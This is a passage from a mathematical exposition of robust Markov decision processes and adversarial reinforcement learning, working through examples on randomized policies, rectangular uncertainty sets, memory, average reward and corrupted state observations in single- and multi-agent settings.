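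The protagonist may now have to randomize. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) credits Wiesemann and colleagues with an example in which every optimal robust policy does so. Grand-Clément proves that at each state some optimal policy mixes at most $d+1$ actions, where $d$ is the dimension of $\mathcal{P}_s$. Two actions are therefore enough with one unknown parameter ($d=1$), and one is enough with no uncertainty ($d=0$). The probabilities can be irrational. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and whole-number rewards, the only optimal policy takes its first action with probability $\sqrt{3} - 1$, or about 0.73.

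### One example, two values

Another of Grand-Clément's examples has three states. From $s_0$, action 1 leads to a good state $G$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to a bad state $B$. Action 2 leads to $G$ with probability $1-p$ and otherwise to $B$. State $G$ gives a reward of 1, state $B$ gives 0, and both return to $s_0$. The adversary can choose any $p$ from 0 to 1.

The example can also be read physically. A robot has to move off a spot on the floor and can push itself left or right, while the adversary pushes it left or right with equal strength. If both pushes are in the same direction, the robot moves off the spot (state $G$). If they are in opposite directions, they cancel and the robot stays where it is (state $B$). Action 1 is a push to the left, and $p$ is the probability that the adversary pushes left.

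Let $g$ be the probability of reaching $G$ on each trip from $s_0$. The reward arrives one step later and the next trip starts two steps later, so with $\gamma = 0.9$

$$V(s_0) = 0.9\,g + 0.81\,V(s_0), \qquad V(s_0) = \frac{0.9\,g}{0.19}.$$

If the adversary sees the action, it pushes the other way every time. Then $g = 0$ and the value is 0, whatever the protagonist does. If the adversary chooses $p$ without seeing the action, and the protagonist takes action 1 with probability $x$, then

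$$g = xp + (1-x)(1-p).$$

The most harmful $p$ is 0 or 1, so $g$ is the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$. The protagonist does best at $x = 1/2$, where $g$ is 1/2 for every $p$ and the value is $0.45/0.19 = 2.37$.

| Probability of action 1 | Worst-case value, action hidden | Worst-case value, action seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.37 | 0 |

A deterministic policy always has the same worst-case value in both games, as the top row of the table illustrates, because an adversary that knows the policy and the state can work out the action without seeing it. The value of the game with visible actions therefore equals the best worst-case value that a deterministic policy can achieve when actions are hidden. Any difference between the values of the two games is what the protagonist gains by randomizing, which is 2.37 here.

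The example also shows a limit to a looser claim in the literature. *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2022) treats the perturbation of a simulator as an opponent and equates the robust policy with a Nash equilibrium, for quite general sets of perturbations. It restricts the protagonist to deterministic policies and assumes a solver that returns an equilibrium, but the three-state example has no equilibrium under that restriction. If the protagonist always takes action 1, the adversary's best response is $p = 0$, and the protagonist then prefers action 2. Announcing $p = 1/2$ in advance does not help, because the adversary would want to change it once the protagonist settled on either action.

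According to Grand-Clément, an equilibrium exists exactly when the protagonist's best worst-case return equals the lowest return the adversary can hold it to by committing to a rule first. For deterministic policies in this example, those returns are 0 and 2.37, so a best robust deterministic policy exists but isn't part of an equilibrium.

### Two differences that turn out not to matter

A robust planning problem still differs from a game in the strategies it allows. In a game, the adversary may draw a transition rule at random, while in the planning problem it picks one rule. This makes no difference when the set of rules is convex, because the distribution of the next state depends only on the average of the rules the adversary might draw. For example, tossing a fair coin between $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ has the same effect as choosing $p = 1/2$, which is already in the set. If the adversary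 sees the action, it has no need to randomize, because it can reach its minimum with a single row.

The protagonist in a Markov game also knows more about the past than a robust planner does. The game's history includes both players' moves, so the protagonist would remember which transition probabilities the adversary had chosen. A robust planner observes the states and its own actions but never those probabilities. The adversary in a game may also react to the history and choose differently on each visit to a state, while in the standard robust problem it fixes one rule before play starts.

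Let $V^*$ be the fixed point of the relevant Bellman equation. The protagonist has a stationary policy that guarantees at least $V^*$ against every adversary, including one that randomizes and remembers everything, and therefore against any fixed rule. The adversary has a single fixed rule that limits every protagonist to at most $V^*$, even one that remembers every past choice of probabilities. So the extra strategies and information in the game help neither side.

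Discounting makes the leftover term in Shapley's argument shrink to zero, and compactness ensures the adversary's minimum exists. The simultaneous case also needs convexity. If the set in the example contained only $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, and the adversary had to keep its first choice, a protagonist with memory could identify that choice after one trip and exploit it.

The correspondence also holds approximately. Badger and colleagues show that if neither side of a policy–rule pair can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, the policy's worst-case return is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible. One $\varepsilon$ bounds how much a different rule could lower this policy's return, and the other bounds how much a different policy could raise the return against this rule.

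### Which transition rules can a trained adversary produce?

In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, the designer usually specifies a set of forces and leaves the uncertainty set implicit. We can derive it. Pinto and colleagues let both networks observe the state and then act in the same time step, so theirs is a simultaneous game. Let $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$ be the simulator's transition rule when the protagonist does $a$ and the adversary applies the force $b$. A stationary adversary applies $b$ with probability $\nu(b \mid s)$. From the protagonist's side, the environment then behaves like one with the transition rule

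$$P_\nu(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a,b),$$

with an integral in place of the sum if forces vary continuously. The uncertainty set consists of all the rules that this formula gives as $\nu$ varies. It is convex, because averaging two force distributions averages the resulting rules. It is state-rectangular as long as the adversary can choose its force distribution separately at each state. In general it is not state-action-rectangular, since one distribution $\nu(\cdot \mid s)$ enters the rows of all the actions at $s$. If the reward also depends on the force, each choice of $\nu$ fixes the expected rewards as well, and the stage payoff remains linear in $\nu$.

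For example, suppose forces add, so that the next position is $s + a + b$, where the adversary chooses $b$ between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The adversary can then produce exactly those transition rules in which the next position is $s + a$ plus noise of size at most $\delta$. The noise can have any distribution within that bound, and the distribution can depend on the state but not on the action $a$.

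If the adversary's network also receives the protagonist's current action as input, it learns $\nu(b \mid s,a)$. The noise can then have a different distribution for each action, and the uncertainty set becomes state-action-rectangular. This turns a simultaneous game into a turn-based one, even though the change to the code may look small. For the robot on its spot, the value falls from 2.37 to 0. More generally, no policy's worst-case value can rise, because the adversary can still use every rule it could use before.

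The difference between the two games also matters at deployment, because practitioners often train a policy that samples its actions and then turn the sampling off. If the adversary sees the action, a suitable deterministic policy has as good a worst-case guarantee as any stochastic one. In the simultaneous game, removing the randomness can remove the guarantee, as the top row of the table shows.

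### What should the adversary be allowed to see?

The right choice depends on what the disturbances represent. A gust of wind does not react to the motor command of the same instant, so a simultaneous adversary is a natural model of it. But the effect of an error in the simulator's parameters can depend on the command. Suppose the simulated sled weighs 1 kg and the real one weighs 1.25 kg. A command of 10 newtons accelerates the real sled at 8 metres per second squared instead of 10, as if the simulator had added a force of −2 newtons. For a command of −10 newtons, the added force would be +2 newtons. The adversary needs to know the command to imitate the extra mass, because the added force must always oppose the command.

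An adversary that sees only the state can still imitate the heavier sled if the protagonist's policy is deterministic, because it can learn to predict the protagonist's action. If the policy is stochastic, the adversary can't imitate the sled exactly. Letting it see the action solves this problem, but also lets it produce many forces that no error in the mass would cause. The protagonist then prepares for worse conditions than the mismatch it is meant to handle.

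*Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, 2021) shows the same distinction. It derives formulas for the most harmful disturbance at several places where an adversary might interfere. If the adversary adds a bias to the motion or to the motor command, the worst disturbance depends only on the state, through the slope of the value function there, but if the adversary alters the model's physical parameters, it also depends on the protagonist's action.

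### Interfering with the action itself

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) proposes two models in which the adversary tampers with the protagonist's action. The same analysis applies to both but gives different results.

In the probabilistic model, the environment carries out the protagonist's action $a$ with probability $1-\alpha$ and the adversary's action $b$ with probability $\alpha$. Let $q(s,a)$ be the value of carrying out $a$ in $s$, including the discounted value of what follows. The payoff of the stage game is

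$$(1-\alpha)\,q(s,a) + \alpha\,q(s,b).$$

No term contains both actions, so the protagonist maximizes $q$ and the adversary minimizes it, each without considering the other's choice. Neither needs to randomize, and the adversary gains nothing from seeing $a$. In the three-state example with $p = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, action 1 always leads to $G$ and action 2 always leads to $B$. The protagonist always picks action 1, the adversary always picks action 2, and play reaches $G$ on 90% of trips. The value is $0.81/0.19 = 4.26$ whether or not the adversary sees the action.

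In the noisy model, the environment executes the blend $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$. This is again an additive force, and the order of moves can matter. If both players push left or right with strength 1 and $\alpha = 1/2$, the blend is a full push when they agree and zero when they disagree. This is the same game as the robot on its spot, with the values 2.37 and 0. Knowing that a policy is action-robust therefore doesn't tell us whether it should randomize.

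### Continuous time

When time is continuous, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation takes the place of the minimax Bellman equation. For a state $x$ that moves at the rate $f(x,u,\xi)$ under the control $u$ and the disturbance $\xi$, with discount rate $\rho$, it is

$$\rho V(x) = \max_u \min_\xi \bigl[\,r(x,u) + \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x,u,\xi)\,\bigr].$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ is the slope of the value function, so the last term is the rate at which the value changes as the state moves. Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of such games in the 1950s.

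Lutter and colleagues work in this setting and state that the maximum and minimum can be swapped. This is true for additive disturbances because $f$ is then a sum of a term in $u$ and a term in $\xi$. The bracket is also such a sum, so each player can optimize its own part separately. The adversary pushes in the direction that decreases the value function fastest, as hard as its limit allows, regardless of the protagonist's current action.

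The robot on its spot differs from this case in the length of its time step. The forces add up there too, but seeing the action gives a large advantage because one push carries the robot far enough that the value of where it lands is not a linear function of the total force. Over a short step of length $h$, a smooth value function is nearly linear, and the terms that mix the two forces are of order $h^2$. There are about $1/h$ steps per unit of time, so the total advantage of seeing the action shrinks roughly in proportion to $h$. If a simulated robot updates its motor commands many times a second, an adversary that adds forces may therefore gain little from seeing the current command.

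Shorter steps do not remove the advantage when the disturbance multiplies the control, as it does when the adversary changes a mass or a motor's strength. If the bracket contains the product $u\xi$ and each player can choose only 1 or −1, the players are playing matching pennies however short the step is. Lutter and colleagues assume that the cost of an action is strictly convex, which makes the bracket concave in $u$. If $u$ can also take any value in an interval, and the disturbance enters linearly and is restricted to a convex set, the minimax theorem gives a saddle point at which neither player randomizes.

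## What if the unknown conditions are linked across states or fixed over time?

Rectangularity lets the adversary choose separately at every state, but many real unknowns are linked across states or fixed over time. A robot's mass, for example, is the same in every state and throughout an episode. A Bellman equation that minimizes state by state lets the mass change from one state or step to the next, so it solves a more pessimistic problem.

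Suppose a sled has to cross two stretches of the same floor. On the first it has to stop at a mark, which works with probability $p$ and earns 1. On the second it has to glide to the far end, which works with probability $1-p$ and earns another 1. The unknown number $p$, anywhere from 0 to 1, measures how well the floor grips. Instead of crossing, the sled can take a detour that earns 0.5 for certain. With $\gamma = 0.9$, crossing earns

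$$p + 0.9\,(1-p) = 0.9 + 0.1\,p,$$

which is at least 0.9 however well the floor grips. The state-by-state minimum combines a floor with no grip on the first stretch and a floor with perfect grip on the second. It values crossing at 0, so the planner takes the detour.

Grand-Clément calls the set of all such combinations the rectangular extension of the original uncertainty set. Each minimum in the Bellman equation involves the rows of only one state, so the equation gives the same answer for a set and its extension. The extension contains the original set, so any guarantee computed this way still holds. The detour does earn 0.5, but choosing it gives up a guarantee of 0.9 to protect against a floor that cannot exist.

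The extension is the right set if conditions can change during an episode. If the adversary can pick a new member of the set at every step, after seeing the current state, links between the rows of different states don't constrain it, because only the current state's rows affect the next transition. Grand-Clément proves that this adversary has exactly the same options under the original set as under its extension.

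An adversary can do much more damage if it may change the unknown number over time. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, there are two states, and the protagonist has no decisions to make and earns 1 whenever the state stays the same. The unknown number is the probability that the next state is the first one, from either state. If the adversary has to keep one number, it cannot push the return below about 4.99 at $\gamma = 0.9$, because a number that makes leaving one state likely also makes staying in the other likely. If it may change the number, it can alternate between 0 and 1 so that the state changes at every step and the return is 0.

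In Pinto and colleagues' method, the adversary picks a new force at every step. If that force stands in for an error in the robot's mass, the protagonist trains for a mass that changes from step to step.

### The best policy can depend on where play starts

When the unknown conditions are linked across states, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state, so no equation that respects the links can always yield one. A small example from Grand-Clément shows why. It has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and one unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1 that affects both. The discount factor is 0, so only the first reward counts.

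In $s_0$, the first action earns 1 with probability $1-p$ and nothing otherwise, while the second action loses 1, so the protagonist should take the first. In $s_1$, the first action is safe and earns nothing. The second is a bet that wins 1 with probability $p$ and loses 1 otherwise. The table gives the worst-case return for three ways of playing in $s_1$.

| Probability of betting in $s_1$ | Start in $s_0$ | Start in $s_1$ | Coin toss decides the start |
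|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If play is certain to start in $s_1$, the protagonist should never bet, because $p$ might be 0. If a coin toss decides the start, it should bet half the time. The bet then works as insurance because it gains when $p$ is high, which is exactly when the reward in $s_0$ is low. Only the first action counts, so memory can't help, and no policy is best for both kinds of start. The Bellman equation gives each state the value 0 and doesn't capture the 0.25.

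The policy that never bets is optimal from both $s_0$ and $s_1$, so checking each starting state separately would not reveal a problem. It fails only when both starts are possible. This cannot happen in a state-rectangular problem, because a single transition rule is the worst for a given policy from every state. Here, the worst $p$ is 1 from $s_0$ and 0 for a betting policy from $s_1$, and the adversary can't choose both.

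Grand-Clément calls a policy uniformly optimal if it is optimal for every starting distribution, and compares this with subgame perfection, the counterpart of Markov perfection for game trees. Unlike the robot on the ledge, a stationary uniformly optimal policy has to act well even in states that play never reaches. When the unknown conditions are linked across states, a planner may have to give up uniform optimality, and with it the property that "perfect" refers to.

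### Why rectangularity is necessary

The example is not a curiosity. Take any compact, convex uncertainty set, with at least two states and two actions. Grand-Clément proves that the following two statements are equivalent:

- For every reward function and every discount factor, some policy is optimal from every starting distribution.
- The set is state-rectangular.

The first statement allows policies with memory, so the theorem rules out solutions with memory as well as stationary ones. A companion theorem shows that, for compact convex sets, the fixed point of the Bellman equation gives the best worst-case return for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors if and only if the set is state-rectangular. For the uniformly optimal policy to be deterministic as well, a convex set has to be state-action-rectangular.

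The proof for the Bellman equation depends on whether one transition rule can be the worst at every state at once. Assign a weight to every transition, and let a state's total be the sum of the expected weights of its rows. Suppose the set of transition rules is not rectangular. Then some combination of rows, each admissible at its own state, lies outside the set. Because the set is convex, a plane separates the combination from it, so there are weights for which the combination has a lower overall total than any member of the set. No member can then reach the minimum at every state, since its overall total would be no higher than the combination's. Grand-Clément turns such weights into one-step rewards for which the Bellman equation gives too low a value. In the sled example, the weight of a stretch is the chance of success on it, and the two minima are at $p=0$ and $p=1$.

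Requiring the property for every reward function is a strong demand, and Grand-Clément points out that the proofs depend on it. A designer with one task in mind needs the property only for that task's rewards. If rewards depend on the current state and action but not on the next state, some non-rectangular sets cause no trouble. For example, suppose the next state is always drawn from one of a few unknown distributions shared by all states, and the current state and action determine only the known odds of using each one. The unknown part of every stage game is then the expected value of the next state under these distributions. The distributions that make this value lowest are the same at every state, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing differently at different states. This exception doesn't apply when the reward is for the distance covered in a step, as is common in walking tasks,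 because that reward depends on where the robot ends up.

Links across states also make testing harder. Grand-Clément shows that finding the worst-case return of even one fixed policy is NP-hard for general convex sets, so no known method is fast on every instance. Testing is easy when only one number is unknown, because a tester can try many values of it, but becomes difficult when many unknown numbers constrain one another.

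### Learning about an adversary that cannot change its mind

If the conditions stay fixed over time, a protagonist with memory can learn them. The robot on its spot, which reaches $G$ if it pushes the same way as the adversary and $B$ if not, shows how much this can help. Its best worst-case value was 2.37 when the adversary chose afresh each time without seeing the action.

Now suppose that the adversary has to pick left or right before play begins and keep to it, like a steady wind. The probability $p$ of a push to the left is then either 0 or 1 throughout. The best stationary policy still tosses a coin on every trip and earns 2.37. Grand-Clément describes a better policy with memory: toss a coin for the first push, repeat that push forever if it led to $G$, and push the other way forever if it led to $B$. After one trip the robot never misses again, so the policy earns

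$$0.9 \left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.81}{0.19}\right) = 4.29$$

against either wind. A robot that knew the direction in advance would earn 4.74. No policy can guarantee more than 4.29, because any way of choosing the first push succeeds half the time on average over the two winds.

The set of rules in this example is state-rectangular, since only the rows at $s_0$ are unknown, but it is not convex. If we let the adversary fix any $p$ from 0 to 1, it can choose 1/2. Every trip then reaches $G$ with probability 1/2 whatever the robot does or remembers, so every policy earns exactly 2.37 and memory no longer raises the guarantee.

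It can still raise the return. After the first trip, the guess-once policy keeps the better push with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$ and the worse one otherwise, so it reaches $G$ on each later trip with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is at least 1/2.

| True value of $p$ | Coin toss on every trip | Guess once, then remember |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 0.75 | 2.37 | 2.85 |
| 0.9 | 2.37 | 3.60 |
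| 1 | 2.37 | 4.29 |

The two policies have the same worst case, so a worst-case criterion alone would rank them equally, even though the one with memory does better in every other case.

Whether to allow $p = 1/2$ depends on how the real wind behaves, because this value describes a wind that picks a new direction at random on every trip, which a steady wind never does. Similarly, an equal mix of the transition rules for a 1 kg sled and a 1.25 kg sled describes a sled whose mass is redrawn at every step, which behaves differently from a 1.125 kg sled. A convex set of transition rules is convenient for the minimax theorem, but it can include conditions that vary over time even when the physical parameter is fixed.

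Convexity does not always remove the value of memory either. If the same unknown number determines the transition probabilities in several states, learning about it can help even when it may take any value between 0 and 1. Grand-Clément's example has two states, and the next state is the first one with probability $p$, whatever the current state and action. The protagonist can bet that the state will stay the same, which earns 0 if right and −1 if wrong, or that it will change, which earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The best stationary policy chooses the first bet with probability 2/3 and guarantees an expected reward of −1/3 per step, or a discounted total of −3.33 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

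Under a policy with memory, the protagonist plays that way for two steps and observes which state came up after the first. From then on it bets that this state will keep coming up, so it bets on staying when it is in that state and on a change otherwise. The policy's worst case is $p = 1/2$, where the protagonist gets −2.66. What it learned in one state is useful in the other because the same $p$ governs both. Choosing $p = 1/2$ makes the observation worthless, just as it made the robot's experience worthless in the wind example, but here it leaves the protagonist with better odds than the worst-case $p$ for a stationary policy.

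### Five failures in 36 cases

So far the answer has depended on who may remember what. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, worked through the possibilities systematically for discounted problems. Each side's rule may depend on the whole history, on the current state and the time, or on the current state alone. This gives nine combinations, which they examined in four settings:

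- The set is state-action-rectangular.
- The set is state-rectangular and convex, and the protagonist may randomize.
- The set is state-rectangular but may not be convex, and the protagonist may randomize.
- The set is state-rectangular, convex or not, and the protagonist must act deterministically.

All 36 cases therefore assume some form of rectangularity. The question in each is whether the robust Bellman equation always gives the best worst-case return. It does in 31 of them. All nine combinations work in the first two settings, and the five failures are in the other two:

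| Protagonist's rule uses | Adversary's rule uses | Protagonist may randomize, set may not be convex | Protagonist must be deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | State and time | Holds | Fails |
| History | State only | Fails | Fails |
| State and time | State only | Fails | Fails |

Whenever the equation fails, the protagonist can condition on more information than the adversary can. If the adversary has at least as much information, as it does in six of the nine combinations in each setting, the equation holds even without convexity.

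Another result of Wang and colleagues explains the first two settings. If exchanging the maximum and the minimum in the Bellman equation leaves its solution unchanged, the equation is correct for every combination of information. The protagonist then gains nothing by discovering the adversary's fixed rule, because the rule limits even a protagonist that knows it. With the wind fixed at left or right, the exchange changes the solution. A protagonist that moves after seeing the wind gets 4.74, while one that has to commit first gets 2.37, so learning the wind's direction is worthwhile.

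Wang and colleagues say that failure is closely tied to the protagonist's ability to learn about the worst-case adversary, and they recommend thinking of the protagonist in these cases as a learner rather than a planner. A deterministic protagonist, which isn't allowed to randomize, can also gain without learning by varying its actions over time instead. In the wind example, a robot that always pushes the same way earns 0 in the worst case. If it alternates between left and right by the clock, it reaches $G$ on every other trip and earns at least 2.12.

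For an unknown mass, the case that matters most is a protagonist with memory against an adversary that fixes one rule. Wang and colleagues propose a policy that explores to estimate the transition probabilities, then uses the estimates to choose its actions. Its worst-case performance approaches the best possible as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows, because the reward lost while exploring becomes small compared with the reward collected afterward.

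They also discuss which adversary suits which application. A stationary adversary represents a real environment that is a Markov decision process with different probabilities from the simulator's. If the real system has hidden variables that neither the sensors nor the simulator capture, its behavior will seem to depend on the past, and an adversary with memory is the better model. Using an adversary with memory restores the Bellman equation, but the policy is then trained against more than a fixed error. Neither choice is safe by default, and researchers who train against an adversary should state which one they intend.

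### Average reward instead of discounting

These arguments rely heavily on discounting. A natural alternative is to maximize the average reward per step over unlimited time. No finite period of play, including exploration, then affects the result, but equilibria in stationary policies may no longer exist.

The Big Match, the earlier example of a game in which a player needs memory, shows how. Each day the adversary writes down 0 or 1 and the protagonist tries to predict which, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first time the protagonist predicts 1, that day's reward is repeated forever. If a protagonist with a stationary policy predicts 1 with any positive probability, it will eventually do so against an adversary that always writes 0, and its reward will be 0 from then on. If it never predicts 1, it will be wrong every day against an adversary that always writes 1.

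With discounting, the protagonist can guarantee a discounted average of 1/2 by predicting 1 with probability $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$ each day. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this probability is 1/11. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, it shrinks to zero, and the limiting policy never predicts 1 and guarantees nothing. So a sequence of equilibrium policies can converge to a policy that is useless under the criterion the sequence was meant to approximate.

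The Big Match is difficult for the protagonist because it can't see the adversary's move. If the adversary instead sees the protagonist's action first and chooses from finitely many transition rules, the game is turn-based. Grand-Clément uses the theory of turn-based games to show that a stationary deterministic policy is then optimal for average reward. Existing theorems on games are harder to apply to state-rectangular problems because they rely on strategies that react to the opponent's past choices, which robust planning does not allow.

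Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, studied when a Bellman equation works for state-rectangular sets under average reward. Their equation is

$$u(s) + \alpha = \max_{x} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_s} \sum_a x(a)\Bigl[r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,u(s')\Bigr].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average reward per step, and $u(s)$ measures the advantage of starting in state $s$. The equation assumes that $\alpha$ is the same from every state. The Big Match violates this assumption because a frozen win gives 1 per step, a frozen loss gives 0, and the players can't leave either state.

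Wang and Si give two conditions, either of which ensures that a solution exists. Both use communicating processes, in which the decision maker can get from any state to any other under some policy. A weakly communicating process can also include states that the process eventually leaves for good under every policy.

The first condition requires that, for any stationary policy the protagonist adopts, the process the adversary then controls is weakly communicating, and that both sides' choices at each state form compact sets. The second condition requires that every transition rule in the uncertainty set gives the protagonist a weakly communicating process, and that the sets of choices are convex as well as compact. A robot that can stay upright but can't get up after a fall does not meet the second condition.

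If the equation has a solution, $\alpha$ is the best worst-case average reward from every starting state, and a stationary policy achieves it against an adversary with memory. This result does not extend to a protagonist with memory facing an adversary that must keep to one fixed rule. For that case, Wang and Si assume that both sides' processes are communicating and their sets are compact. The best average is then the solution $\alpha'$ of the equation with the maximum and minimum swapped, and a stationary policy is optimal only if $\alpha' = \alpha$.

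The robot in the steady wind meets these assumptions. Each trip takes two steps and earns at most 1. Tossing a coin on every trip gives $\alpha = 1/4$, while a robot that knows the wind gets $\alpha' = 1/2$. The guess-once policy also averages 1/2, because one failed trip at the start does not affect a long-run average. No stationary policy can guarantee more than 1/4. If the wind may have any fixed $p$ from 0 to 1, both equations give 1/4, and the coin toss is optimal again.

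## What if the adversary corrupts what the agent observes?

In every model so far, the players saw the true current state before acting, and Shapley's theorem depends on this. A real robot sees only sensor readings. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS position. If the reading is slightly wrong, a route that looks safe can lead into a wall.

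In the state-adversarial model, the adversary sees the true state $s$ and shows the protagonist an observation $o$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, which usually contains states close to $s$. The protagonist treats $o$ as the state and picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid o)$. The reward and the next state still depend on the true state and the action. The adversary can do harm only by misleading the protagonist, because it can't push the robot or change the friction.

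As in the earlier models, finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy is a single-agent problem, here with the observations in $B(s)$ as the adversary's moves. The policy's worst-case values solve

$$V(s) = \min_{o \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid o) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that the right-hand side is a contraction, so value iteration finds the solution. A single deterministic adversary is the worst from every state. Testing a given policy is therefore straightforward when the states are few enough to list, but choosing the policy is much harder.

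### Two agents and two states

Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, extend the model to several agents, each with its own adversary, and analyze a small game. Two agents share one reward and have two actions each. All that matters is whether they pick the same action:

| True state | Same action | Different actions |
|---|---|---|
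| $s_1$ | Earn 1, move to $s_2$ | Earn 0, stay in $s_1$ |
| $s_2$ | Earn 0, move to $s_1$ | Earn 1, stay in $s_2$ |

The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step is worth 100. The adversaries may show either state at any time.

With accurate observations, the agents would pick the same action in $s_1$ and different actions in $s_2$, and earn 100 from either start. Under attack this policy earns 0, because the adversaries always show the wrong state. The agents do better if they ignore what they see:

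| Probability of picking the same action | Worst case from $s_1$ | Worst case from $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 33.56 | 66.44 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 50.25 | 49.75 |

Every row adds up to 100. This follows from comparing two copies of the game, one starting in $s_1$ and the other in $s_2$, with each agent acting the same way in both. If the agents' actions match each other, both copies switch states. Otherwise, both stay where they are. The copies are therefore always in opposite states, and whatever the agents do earns 1 in exactly one of them. Together the copies earn 1 per step, which is worth 100.

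If the adversaries always show $s_1$, the agents' observations are the same in both copies. Therefore, no policy that relies on observations alone can guarantee values that add up to more than 100.

No policy is therefore best from both states. Always picking different actions guarantees 100 from $s_2$, so a policy that was best from both would have to guarantee 100 there too. But any policy that does so guarantees 0 from $s_1$, where tossing coins guarantees 50. Zhang and colleagues had already proved the same for one agent. In their example, always staying put guarantees 0, 100 and 100 from the three states, while tossing a coin guarantees 50 from each.

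### A fixed point without an equilibrium

The robust Bellman equation nevertheless has exactly one solution. If we treat the team as a single protagonist, the equation is

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{o \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid o) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

Han and colleagues write an equation of this kind for each agent, holding the policies of the other agents and their adversaries fixed. They prove that the equation has a unique fixed point, using the same contraction argument as for Shapley's operator.

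In the two-state game, the fixed point is 100 at both states. At $s_1$, under the best $\pi$, both agents pick the same action whatever they see, which is worth $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$. At $s_2$, they pick different actions from each other whatever they see, which is also worth 100. The adversaries cannot interfere with either policy, but the agents would have to know the true state to switch between them.

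This happens in every state-adversarial problem with one protagonist. The equation has a separate maximum at each true state, so $\pi$ can prescribe the best action for that state after every observation, and the adversary has no influence. The equation therefore reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation, and its solution is the value the protagonist would have if it always saw the true state.

Shapley gets from the fixed point to an equilibrium by playing a saddle point at each state. That step fails here because the same observation can come from several true states, and a stationary policy must use the same action probabilities in all of them, while the saddle points for those states may require different ones. The fixed point is still an upper bound on what any stationary policy can guarantee, but there may be no policy that reaches it.

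When the team is treated as one player, the two-state game also has no single pair of policies that is an equilibrium from both starting states, which Markov perfection requires. The team's policy in such a pair would need to have the best worst case from both states, which is impossible. Each starting state does have its own equilibrium in stationary policies. If the adversaries always show $s_1$, a best response for the team is to always pick the same action if play starts in $s_1$, and to always pick different actions if play starts in $s_2$.

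Han and colleagues define equilibrium differently, requiring only that no single agent or adversary can gain by deviating alone. Their proof that such an equilibrium may not exist uses a variant of the two-state game, but that variant has an equilibrium. If both agents toss fair coins, they match half the time even if one of them changes its policy, so nobody gains by deviating alone. Han and colleagues instead show that no policy is best for the team from both states.

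The theorem is still true, and a small change to the original game proves it. If the second agent has only one action, the first agent alone decides whether their actions match. The first agent then faces the same problem as the whole team, so no equilibrium holds from both states.

### Choosing a starting point

One fix, from Han and colleagues, is to look for the policy with the highest worst-case value averaged over a given distribution of starting states, rather than the highest value from every state. They prove that such a policy exists in every finite game, because the average is a continuous function of the policy's probabilities. This result is weaker than the existence of a saddle point.

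As with unknown conditions that are linked across states, the best policy depends on where play starts. Suppose the two-state game starts in $s_1$ with probability $w$. Always picking different actions averages $100(1-w)$, and always picking the same action averages $49.75 + 0.5w$, so always picking different actions is best whenever $w$ is below 1/2. At $w = 0.49$ it averages 51 but guarantees nothing from $s_1$. At $w = 0.51$ always picking the same action is best, and it guarantees about 50 from either state. A designer who is unsure of the starting distribution may prefer to always pick the same action in both cases, since this gives up only about 1 on average at $w = 0.49$.

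Han and colleagues also trained neural networks for this objective, updating the agents' and adversaries' networks along gradients in opposite directions. In one task, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. Under attack, their method averaged a reward of −401, while the best of three existing methods averaged −516. The existing methods scored between −391 and −382 with accurate observations, so the new method did only slightly worse under attack than they did without one. But the attackers had trained against the new method's agents as those agents learned. A new attacker trained against the finished policy might do more damage.

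### Restricting the adversary to relabelling

He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, restrict the adversary instead. They state that finite games with a shared reward have an equilibrium that holds from every state if the perturbation is a bijection (a one-to-one mapping).

As written, the condition requires only that different moves by the adversary at any given true state produce different observations. The adversary can still show the same observation in two different states. Zhang and colleagues' three-state example satisfies the condition, yet it has no equilibrium that holds from every state. The proof solves a separate game for each true state and then treats the solutions as a single policy, although two of them may prescribe different actions for the same observation.

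Han and colleagues show that under a stricter condition, where the adversary must use one fixed one-to-one relabelling of the states, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov game whose states are the labels. For example, a sensor that always swaps $s_1$ and $s_2$ does no lasting harm, because the agent can learn which state each label stands for.

However, the relabelling has to be fixed in advance. Suppose the adversaries can choose before play whether to report every state correctly or swap the two throughout. To guarantee 100 from $s_2$, the team must pick different actions whichever state is reported, and it then earns 0 from $s_1$. The two states therefore conflict again, even though both of the adversaries' options are one-to-one.

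### Memory and beliefs

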